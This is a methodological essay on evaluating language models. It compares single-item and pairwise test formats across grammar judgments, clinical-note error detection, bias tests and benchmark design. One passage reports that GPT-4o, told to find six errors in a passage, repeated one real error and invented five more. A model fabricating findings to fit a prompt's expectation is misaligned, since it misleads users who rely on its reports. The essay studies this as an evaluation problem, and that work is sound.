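The argument about grammar began with Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, was grammatically correct, and repeated each question ten times. The models were right 57% of the time and answered "yes" 75% of the time, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences.

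*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) used the same material and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers wrote a counterpart for each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, then checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. Performance was perfect or nearly perfect on every construction except one, which people also found hard.

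They also repeated the yes-or-no test with the exact prompt that Dentella and colleagues had shown to people, which asked for one of two letters. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of the four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 beat the human participants, but the two older models, davinci2 and davinci3, stayed near chance.

A bad threshold explains only a small part of the disagreement. In the original test, davinci3 answered "yes" 89% of the time and was right 56% of the time, so it must have answered "yes" for about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. Under the normal-distribution model, these rates give a d′ of 0.64. With the best threshold, davinci3 would have reached 63% accuracy, and on random pairs it would have scored 68%. Neither figure is close to perfect. Hu and colleagues also changed the test by matching the sentences and by measuring each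 sentence's probability instead of asking the model about it.

Critics replied that people can judge a sentence without a second one beside it. They argued that if probability were a good guide to grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found classified 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. The same probabilities that were almost perfect on matched pairs were therefore not much better than chance on single sentences, much like V-JEPA's average surprise on IntPhys.

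*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why this should happen. A sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as on whether it is well formed. GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons. Two versions of one sentence say nearly the same thing, so comparing them cancels most of the effect of meaning. The paper's tests on English and Chinese sentence pairs largely supported the theory. Probabilities within pairs were positively correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning. In English, pair accuracy was about 80%, while the AUC never exceeded 0.75.

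*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that isolate the effect of matching. The team used BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 matched sentence pairs, and scored every sentence separately. One score was the average log-probability of the sentence's words. The other came from a linear probe trained to tell ordinary sentences from ones with words randomly added, removed or shuffled. The last column of the table applies the earlier formulas to their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

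| Score | Random pairs (AUC) | Matched pairs | Implied correlation within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 60% | 78% | about 0.9 |
| Probe | 76% | 84% | about 0.5 |

Matching adds 18 points to the first score and 8 to the second. The probe seems to respond less to a sentence's content, so its accuracy falls less when there is no matched partner. This suggests that low accuracy on single sentences partly reflects a poor choice of score. Li and Kim (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, which tested 25 models using probes with a fixed boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so it can show that a model's activations contain information about grammar without showing that the model would use that information to answer a question.

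Researchers still disagree about whether probabilities are a reliable proxy for grammar. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) argue that they are not in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) uses matched pairs but explicitly leaves the question open. The matched-pair method has spread to more than a hundred languages, according to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), which adds that native speakers don't always agree with the intended answers.

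The evidence supports each side on a different claim. Matched pairs show that a grammatical error usually lowers a sentence's probability, but not that a model can judge whether a given sentence is correct. Dentella and colleagues tested that ability in three models, but those models are now obsolete, so their 57% score is weak evidence about current ones.

### Why subtraction misleads

Subtracting one format's accuracy from the other's is the simplest way to compare them, but the result mixes the effect of comparison with the effects of several other differences between the formats.

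The two formats may have different chance levels. A common correction, which Qian and colleagues include among their options, is (score − chance)/(1 − chance), with negative results set to zero. It turns both 76% with two candidates and 64% with four into 52%. But the correction assumes that a model either identifies the right answer or guesses at random. If the model's evidence for each candidate instead varies in strength, a model with a d′ of 1 scores 76% with two candidates and 55% with four. The correction turns these scores into 52% and 40%, so the same ability appears to shrink as the list gets longer.

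Thresholds and the mix of classes affect only the single-item score. Many models in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* lean towards "yes" or "maybe" on one set of questions, which raises their scores because unusually many of the correct answers are "yes". Newer models lean that way less and score lower. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a paper on assessing building damage, likewise notes that if a test contains many severe cases, a lower threshold for rating damage as severe can raise accuracy and macro F1 even when the model gets worse at telling the cases apart.

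The prompts also give the model different information. Besides revealing that exactly one candidate is positive, a pairwise prompt often explains the class by asking which candidate is "more" of something, while a single-item prompt may leave the model to work out what counts as positive. This difference can have a large effect, as it did for the grammar models that lost their bias after a change of wording.

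The two formats also differ in their number of independent observations, partly because each pairwise choice uses two items. Pairs can also reuse items, so it is easy to misjudge the amount of data behind a pairwise percentage. With 100 positive and 100 negative items, a tester can form 10,000 pairs, but they all draw on the same 200 items. If the AUC is 0.77, treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 points, while Hanley and McNeil's formula gives about 3.3. Repeating questions causes the same problem. Dentella and colleagues collected 2,400 responses, but from only three models and 80 sentences.

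Finally, a tester has to treat ties consistently. Wang and colleagues' AUC gives half credit for a tie, while their accuracy on matched pairs gives none. The mismatch makes almost no difference for sentence probabilities, which are rarely equal, but with ratings from 1 to 5 it could hide most of the benefit of matching.

### Converting a single-item score

A fairer method is to predict pairwise accuracy from the single-item result and compare the observed accuracy with that prediction. A balanced accuracy of 70% with a well-placed threshold implies a d′ of about 1.05 and a predicted accuracy of 77% on random pairs. If the model scores 90% on those pairs, 13 points of the 20-point difference between the formats remain to be explained.

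If the threshold may be off, the calculation needs both the share of positive items flagged (H) and the share of negative items flagged (F), not just balanced accuracy. Dong and colleagues give the standard formulas. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z is the inverse of Φ, and the threshold lies −½(z(H) + z(F)) from the midpoint between the two averages. The table applies these formulas to two models with the same balanced accuracy.

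| Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Balanced accuracy | d′ | Predicted on random pairs | Unexplained if the model scores 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 77% | 13 points |
| 95% | 55% | 70% | 1.52 | 86% | 4 points |

The formulas fail if a model flags all or none of the items in a class, because z is then infinite. *FearCaut-Qwen* uses a common fix, adding 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the total, so 100 out of 100 becomes 99.5%.

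The predictions also assume normal distributions of equal width. Even without that assumption, the earlier limit on random pairs (82% when balanced accuracy at the best threshold is 70%) would leave at least 8 points unexplained.

If the 90% comes from matched pairs, matching alone could account for it. With a d′ of 1.05, a correlation of about 0.67 between the two scores in a pair is enough to raise accuracy from 77% to 90%. Sentence probabilities on BLiMP have a much higher correlation than this.

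Subtraction and conversion give very different answers on real data from Yoon and colleagues. Besides the clinical claims, they tested models on CoLA, a set of sentences from linguistics publications labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Llama-3.2-3B was 63% accurate on single sentences, and the ratings from its pairwise comparisons had an AUC of 0.83, an apparent gain of 20 points. But the published precision and recall imply that about 68% of the sentences were acceptable, so answering "acceptable" every time would have beaten the model. They also imply that the model accepted 55% of the acceptable sentences and 18% of the others. That gives a d′ of 1.04 and a predicted 77% on random pairs, which reduces the gain to 6 points. Each rating drew on several comparisons, and the researchers reported the round with the highest AUC, so even those 6 points may not come from seeing two sentences together.

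### Four steps from one format to the other

Conversion shows how much of a gap needs explaining. To find its source, a tester can move from one format to the other in stages, keeping the model and items the same. The scheme below combines methods already described and is not an established standard.

| Step | What the tester does | What changes from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a yes-or-no verdict on each item and calculates balanced accuracy | |
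| 2 | Gets a graded score for each item and compares the scores in random pairs | Two observations per decision, and no threshold |
| 3 | Compares the same scores in matched pairs | Shared variation cancels |
| 4 | Shows both members of each matched pair in one prompt | The model can read them together |

The change from step 1 to step 2 combines two effects. To separate them, the tester can choose the best threshold on some items and measure balanced accuracy on the rest. Any improvement over step 1 comes mainly from the better threshold, and most of the remaining gap to step 2 comes from having two observations.

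The only change between steps 2 and 3 is which scores the tester compares. That change added 18 points for sentence probabilities on BLiMP and nearly 40 for V-JEPA's average surprise. But it doesn't always help, as Cichoń and Dmitruk found with six open models on vulnerable code.

Joint reading enters only at step 4. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) suggests roughly how large its effect might be, although the options in that test were not matched pairs. The paper tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a set of choices. Taking the option with the highest probability of "yes" was right 79% of the time, even with full credit for ties, compared with 85% for a direct choice among the same options. The effect can also be zero or negative. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) describes earlier work in which scoring options in isolation left accuracy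 essentially unchanged, and listing the options on HellaSwag cut accuracy by more than half.

A gain at step 4 may come from reasoning or from a shortcut, so a large gain is a reason to edit the suspected cue and rerun the step. To limit position bias and other side effects of the format, the tester should average over both orders, give half credit for ties and allow the same amount of reasoning in each condition.

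Most published experiments skip some of these steps. St. Amand and colleagues' self-recognition tests, for example, go straight from single verdicts to side-by-side choices.

### Getting a graded score

Steps 2 and 3 need a number for each item, and there are several ways to get one from an LLM. The most direct is to ask a yes-or-no question and divide the probability of "Yes" as the next word by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model assigns 30% to "Yes" and 10% to "No", the score is 0.75.

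The probability a model assigns to "yes" works poorly as a score when the model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then and the probability is close to 0 or 1. The tester can instead run the question 20 times and use the share of "yes" answers.

A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5 or as a percentage. As Cacioli explains, each level of the scale acts as a separate threshold, so one round of ratings gives several points on the ROC curve. The pattern of these points shows whether the evidence varies more for one class than for the other. The drawback is that ties are common, as they are with LLM judges.

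A model's stated confidence can disagree with its word probabilities. The probability of "Yes" is how likely the model is to continue the text with that word, so it also depends on the wording of the question and any general preference for "yes" or "no". A stated confidence of 90% is generated text, and the model may have learned that confident answers usually come with numbers like that, whatever the evidence for this item.

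The disagreement is harmless if both scores rank the items the same way, because AUC and pairwise accuracy depend only on which score is higher. A model that always overstates its confidence can still rank items perfectly. But two scores from one model may rank the items quite differently. On BLiMP, the rank correlation between sentence probability and the probe's score was only 0.23 to 0.31 in the six models Wang and colleagues tested.

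Asking a model about a sentence and measuring the probability it assigns to that sentence can also give different results. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared the two methods on matched grammatical pairs. A model may produce grammatical text without having learned what "a good sentence of English" means, in which case its "Yes" probabilities understate what it has learned about grammar.

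Probabilities from a side-by-side choice can't replace separate scores. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three models, including Jev, on lists with several right answers. The models put most of the probability on one right answer and gave different probabilities to identical copies of the same answer. A low probability in a list may therefore mean only that another candidate received more of the probability. But separate yes-or-no questions about each choice identified the full set of right answers less often in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

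Since no method is clearly best, a tester should repeat steps 2 and 3 with a second kind of score. For Llama-3.1-8B, matching added 18 points with one score and 8 with another, so the size of the gain depends on the choice of score, not only on the model and the test.

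## Designing benchmarks that do not overstate ability

The right benchmark format depends on how people will use the result. A hospital that screens notes as they arrive needs a single-item test, while a clinic that picks the better of two drafts needs a pairwise one.

A screening test also has to account for how rare the positive class is. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether LLMs can spot faulty references in academic papers, such as citations of papers that don't exist. About 54% of the references in its main test set were faulty. The last column below shows the calculated results if only 2% were.

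| Model | Faulty references flagged | Valid references flagged | F1 | Share of flags that are right, in the test | Share of flags that are right, if 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 0.89 | 87% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 0.77 | 71% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 0.63 | 92% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest F1 of the three, but at the lower base rate its flags are four times as likely to be right as GPT-5.1's. However, it misses half of the faulty references, so a journal would have to decide which kind of error is worse.

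*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) recommends that benchmarks state their assumed base rate and report the share of positives caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports this share, using a main threshold that flags 1% of 5,000 human-written abstracts set aside for calibration. Measuring a rate that low takes many negative items. The margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points with 5,000 items, but with 200, a 1% rate is only two false alarms.

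A tester can measure the two flag rates on a balanced test set and calculate precision for any base rate, as in the table, so the set doesn't need a realistic mix of classes. But the negative items must resemble what the model will see in use, and corrected versions of faulty notes may not do so. Testers don't need a realistic base rate if they only want to know whether a model can tell the classes apart at all.

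### Two conclusions about social bias

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) found in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* that the choice of format can reverse a conclusion about bias. They adapted several bias tests to run in both isolated and comparative formats. In a simplified example from the paper, a school is hiring a math teacher. In the isolated version, the question is whether the school should hire Mary. In the comparative version, it is whether the school should hire Mary or James, and nothing in the question favours either candidate.

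The researchers measured bias with a "parity gap" between −1 and 1, where 0 means equal treatment. In the isolated format, the gap is the rate of "yes" answers for one group minus the rate for the other. In the comparative format, it is the rate at which the model picks one group minus the rate at which it picks the other. Ten models answered every prompt 25 times, and the comparisons used both orders.

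On DiscrimEvalGen, a test about who should receive some advantage, Llama 3.1 70B had a comparative gap of 0.77 in favour of women, so it picked the woman about 89% of the time. Its isolated gap was close to zero, which suggests no gender preference.

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that comparison reveals hidden bias, but a forced choice can also make a weak preference look strong. A model that answers "yes" for every qualified applicant has an isolated gap of zero between Mary and James, even if it slightly favors Mary. When it has to choose between them, that slight preference can decide nearly every case. The comparative gap therefore measures how consistent a preference is, which may differ from how strong it is.

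The two formats didn't differ significantly when the prompt contained enough information to determine the answer. The gap also shrank when models answered without reasoning first, falling from 0.77 to 0.24 for Llama 3.1 70B on DiscrimEvalGen.

Offering a neutral option doesn't solve the problem. On DiscrimEvalGen, Llama 3.1 70B chose "prefer not to answer" 92% of the time when it was available, but its remaining choices still had a gap of 0.33. The paper calls the option's effect on the remaining choices marginal, which understates it for some tests. On BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, the gap fell by more than 5 points in nine of the ten models. Benchmark designers who include a neutral option should therefore report both how often models choose it and how they split their other answers.

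Marcuzzi and colleagues advise researchers to use comparison as a stress test for bias, and developers to recast comparative tasks as isolated ones where they can. An employer who asks an LLM to choose between two finalists still needs the comparative result. One prompt wording isn't enough in either format. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* that prompt details unrelated to fairness caused most of the variation in scores and could reverse the apparent bias.

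### Building the pairs

Matched pairs are worth building even for a single-item test, because they show whether a model responds to the error or to the rest of the text. If only one version in each pair is edited, traces of the editing could give away the faulty version. For clinical notes, a designer can edit the same sentence in both versions, replacing the original drug with an unsuitable one in the first and an equally suitable one in the second. The faulty version should be the longer one in half of the pairs.

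This doubles the editing work, and some errors have no harmless counterpart. Balancing is also unnecessary if the same cue will be available in practice. A tool that reviews software patches will have the code from before and after each patch, so it can legitimately use the fact that fixes usually add code.

Benchmarks need to control for style in a similar way. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which tests LLM judges, includes plain, polished and length-padded variants of its items, each linked to the plain original. A tester can check whether a judge's verdict changes when only the presentation changes.

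A benchmark's overall score also depends on its mix of error types. Ulusan and colleagues built their proof benchmark from equal numbers of five kinds of wrong proof. The judge model CompassJudger-14B was right on 100% of the pairs in which the wrong "proof" was Python code instead of Lean, but on only 2% of those in which it was long and elaborate. Its overall score was 35%, and it would have been 19% without the Python pairs. Publishing a score for each type prevents an easy type from hiding failure on the others, although each score is based on fewer pairs.

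Both members of a pair should stay in the same part of a dataset. In HALLMARK's hidden test set, 109 of the 244 faulty references are altered versions of valid references in the public data. A model trained on the public data might remember the correct version, and so could compare the two versions instead of judging one alone. Kim and colleagues prevented this overlap between their two public sets.

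In a side-by-side test, a designer can include pairs with no error and pairs with two. If a quarter of the pairs contain no error, half contain one and a quarter contain two, knowing that one note is wrong does not help the model judge the other. However, the model then needs a threshold again, and only half of the pairs test whether it can rank a faulty note above a correct one. Pairs with no error or two are unnecessary if the real user will always have exactly one right candidate.

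### Checking the labels

Cichoń and Dmitruk argue that a score is representative only if the pairs can be decided from the function's text. To confirm that they can, experts have to judge each version without seeing the other, because an expert who sees both may correctly pick the faulty one even if nobody could judge either version alone.

LLMs are a poor substitute for these experts. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* used 348 English sentence pairs, each judged by about 20 people. In 19 pairs, the label was doubtful because no more than half of the people chose the sentence labeled acceptable. LLMs that chose between the two sentences agreed with the human majority slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but they caught only 9% to 20% of the doubtful labels, compared with 47% for a single person. Their agreement with the majority was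 high because most labels were right and the LLMs rarely disagreed with any label.

The LLMs' mistakes also inflated the scores of the models under test. Across the English pairs and a larger Quebec French set, deleting the pairs that the main LLM checker had flagged raised the average accuracy of ten language models by 5.6 points more than deleting random pairs. Many of the deleted pairs were clear to people, but the models got them wrong. Human checking is slow and expensive, but using LLMs instead can cause the inflation that checking is meant to prevent.

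### Removing shortcuts without adding flaws

Before publishing a benchmark, its designers should run baselines that use only the lengths, only the answer options or only word counts. But deleting every pair that a baseline solves can create a new shortcut. The length rule, which picks the shorter function as vulnerable, gets 875 of Cichoń and Dmitruk's 1,000 pairs right. Deleting those would leave 125 pairs in which the vulnerable function is always longer, so a model could score 100% by picking the longer one.

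A better remedy is to keep the 125 pairs and add 125 random pairs from the other group, which lowers the length rule's accuracy to 50%. This discards three-quarters of the data. If that would leave too few pairs, designers can keep them all and report the two groups separately.

Options-only scores can overstate how often models use shortcuts, because a model may infer the missing question from the options. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone and then guess the missing question. Given the options "used motor oil", "used soda can", "used styrofoam plates" and "leftover medicine", a model might choose the can because it is the only drink container, which is a shortcut, or because it has worked out that the question is about recycling. The researchers counted a right answer as a shortcut only if the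 guessed question was wrong. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the apparent rate of shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

The 6% may be too low, because a model that has memorised a test could also reproduce the hidden question. The same researchers found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. Options-only accuracy is therefore most useful for picking out items that need checking.

Balepur and colleagues also examined attempts to repair benchmarks, and found that fixing one flaw often introduced another.

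| Repair | Intended change | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, filtered to make GoldenSwag | Questions with several right answers fell from 18% to 4% | Grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79% |
| MMLU, given more wrong options to make MMLU-Pro | Average accuracy fell from 79% to 63% | Questions with several right answers rose from 10% to 22%, and those with implausible wrong options from 7% to 17% |
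| TruthfulQA questions, rewritten by three LLMs | Questions with two or more writing errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68% | 56% to 68% of questions gained a new error |

In one MMLU-Pro question, the right answer is that an element's atomic number changes by "zero", but an LLM added "does not change" as an option that was meant to be wrong. Models do worse on such a question only because two of its options are right.

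The exact percentages are uncertain because LLM judges detected these flaws, and they agreed only moderately with human annotators. The best single judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 for writing errors. It makes sense to rerun every check after each repair, including checks for flaws the repair wasn't meant to affect.

### Running the test

To support a claim about single items, the tester should put the two members of a pair in separate prompts, as in Zhang and Beheshti's tests of clinical notes. To use fewer requests, the tester can put several items in one prompt but never both members of a pair. In the study of LLM validation, LLMs rated sentences in batches of 12 arranged this way. This is a compromise, because the other items in the batch can still affect the model's threshold. To support a pairwise claim, the tester should run each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of requests.

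A benchmark prompt shouldn't give the model information it won't have in use. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six LLMs to find the language errors in 123 passages. Some prompts overstated the number of errors by two, and others understated it by two. The GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the higher number than with the lower one. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error without a hint. When told to find six, it repeated that one and invented five more. The two Gemini models barely responded to the hints.

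Giving the models the true number of errors raised their score for counting errors by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the quality of their corrections by only 0.04. Yang recommends leaving the number out unless the test is about how models use it. The prompt "Exactly one of these two notes is wrong" gives a similar hint, because it tells the model how many notes are wrong. It is fair to tell a model the base rate if the eventual user would know it and the benchmark's documentation reports the wording.

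Small choices in how verdicts are extracted can also affect the score. Cichoń and Dmitruk's program looked for "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" straight after "Verdict:", and one model put its verdicts in bold type. The program missed 14% of that model's verdicts, and allowing for the formatting raised its pair-correct rate from 8% to 11%. The researchers recommend extracting verdicts by a fixed rule and reporting how often an LLM that reads the full answer disagrees with the extracted verdict.

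### What to report

Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend publishing the rates of all four pair outcomes, the net score, the result expected from a model that ignores the text, and an interval for the pair-correct rate. They advise against publishing a score for separate functions on its own. They would rank one model above another only if the interval for their difference, measured on the same pairs, excludes zero. This rule separated only three of the 36 neighbouring positions in their own rankings.

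Zhang and Beheshti recommend reporting the pair-correct rate and the independence ratio next to F1, and suggest that hospitals use paired tests to screen models before adopting them. They say pair-level scoring matters less when balanced accuracy is around 90%. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity must get at least 80% of pairs right, which leaves little room for bias to mislead anyone. Ulusan and colleagues advise testing judges on both separate scoring and side-by-side comparison, because the two formats reveal different weaknesses.

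The table of scores should also give the flag rate and chance level for each score, since neither is obvious from a percentage. To calculate an interval for a score, the tester should draw pairs at random with replacement, keeping both verdicts of each pair together, recalculate the score, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Resampling single notes would ignore the correlation between verdicts in a pair. If several pairs come from one patient or software project, the tester should resample patients or projects instead.

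### Asking for a written answer

In a free-response test, the model must write what is wrong and how to fix it. It has no options to choose from, and it gets no credit for flagging a vulnerable function for the wrong reason, which GPT-4o did in Li and colleagues' example of the message-length bug.

The difficulty is in the grading. Yang had models write out corrected passages, which a program compared with the edits of two human annotators. This method counts a valid correction as an error if neither annotator made it. Graders also need to agree on what an error is. Kim and colleagues found that the best-ranked tool for checking references depended on whether an inaccurate citation of a real paper counted as a hallucination.

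Some tasks don't suit free response. If the question is whether a machine wrote an essay, for example, there may be no particular sentence to quote or correct. For error detection, a good compromise is to ask for a verdict, the faulty words and a correction, and to publish separate scores for verdicts and complete answers.

### Collecting labels by comparison

People often find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to grade either one, so comparative labels can be cheaper and more consistent. This is a reason to collect labels by comparison, but not an objection to single-item tests, since the model can still judge one item at a time.

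The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into a score for each item. If two items have scores a and b, the probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). A set of 500 items has 124,750 possible pairs, but *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) points out that a limited selection can be enough to recover the scale. Comparing each item ten times would take 2,500 judgments.

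Comparisons alone can't determine where one class ends and the other begins. Adding 5 to every score leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so the same comparisons are consistent with all the essays being good or all being bad. Experts still have to label some essays as good or bad to set the boundary.

Comparative labels aren't always reliable either. In the study of LLM validation, the researchers randomly split each pair's judges into two halves and compared how strongly each half supported the intended answer. The correlation was 0.54 for the English pairs and 0.45 for the Quebec French ones. The correlations are low partly because most pairs had strong support, which leaves little variation to correlate.

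### A specification for 500 pairs

The following design tests whether a model can detect errors in short clinical notes.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Screening notes one at a time |
| Pairs | 500, each from a different patient, with an edit to the same sentence in both versions |
| Balance | 125 errors each in diagnosis, drug, dose and infectious organism; the faulty note is longer in half of the pairs |
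| Expert check | Three clinicians judge each note, and nobody sees both versions; a pair stays only if the majority is right on both notes |
| Baselines | Length alone, and a word-count classifier trained on other pairs |
| Main run | One note per prompt, with no hint about how many notes contain errors; the majority of three verdicts counts |
| Second run | Both notes in one prompt, in both orders, with the statement that exactly one is wrong |
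| Ordinary notes | 1,000 unedited notes, to estimate false alarms in use |
| Reserve | 100 further pairs for adjusting the threshold after the main run |

The expert check is the most expensive part. Three readings of 1,000 notes at three minutes each take 150 hours, not counting the pairs that fail the check. The check also removes notes that clinicians find difficult, so the designers should publish how many pairs they rejected. If errors are rare in the unedited notes, those notes don't need labels, because the model's flag rate on them will be close to its false-alarm rate.

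With 500 pairs, a pair-correct rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 4 points. With 200 pairs, the margin would be about 7 points, which is too wide to distinguish many models. The results below are invented, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Invented results | Model A | Model B | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair correct | 40% (36–44) | 30% (26–34) | 25% |
| Both flagged | 28% | 64% | 25% |
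| Both cleared | 28% | 4% | 25% |
| Reversed | 4% | 2% | 25% |
| Net score (points) | 36 (31–41) | 28 (24–32) | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 68% | 94% | 50% |
| Specificity | 68% | 34% | 50% |
| Flag rate | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Side by side, average of both orders | 84% | 88% | 50% |
| Flag rate on unedited notes | 30% | 62% | 50% |

Model B has the higher F1, but Model A has the higher net score. Suppose resampling the same pairs for both models gives a range of 3 to 13 points for A's 8-point lead. Model A is then the better model as supplied. However, the normal-distribution formulas give a d′ of 0.94 for A and 1.14 for B, which suggests that B separates the notes better but has a badly placed threshold. The reserved pairs would show whether adjusting B's threshold puts it ahead.

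| Claim | Does the test support it? |
|---|---|
| As supplied, A tells faulty notes from correct ones better than B | Yes, for errors of these four types |
| A would still be better after both thresholds were adjusted | No; the d′ estimates point the other way |
| B finds 88% of errors | No; it had both versions and knew that exactly one was wrong |
| A can pick the better of two drafts | Only if exactly one draft is wrong and they otherwise nearly match |
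| A is ready to screen a hospital's notes | No; if 1% of 10,000 notes contained an error, about 3,000 notes would be flagged and only about 68 of those flags would be right |
| A notices when a note leaves out an important finding | No; every error in the test replaces correct information with wrong information |
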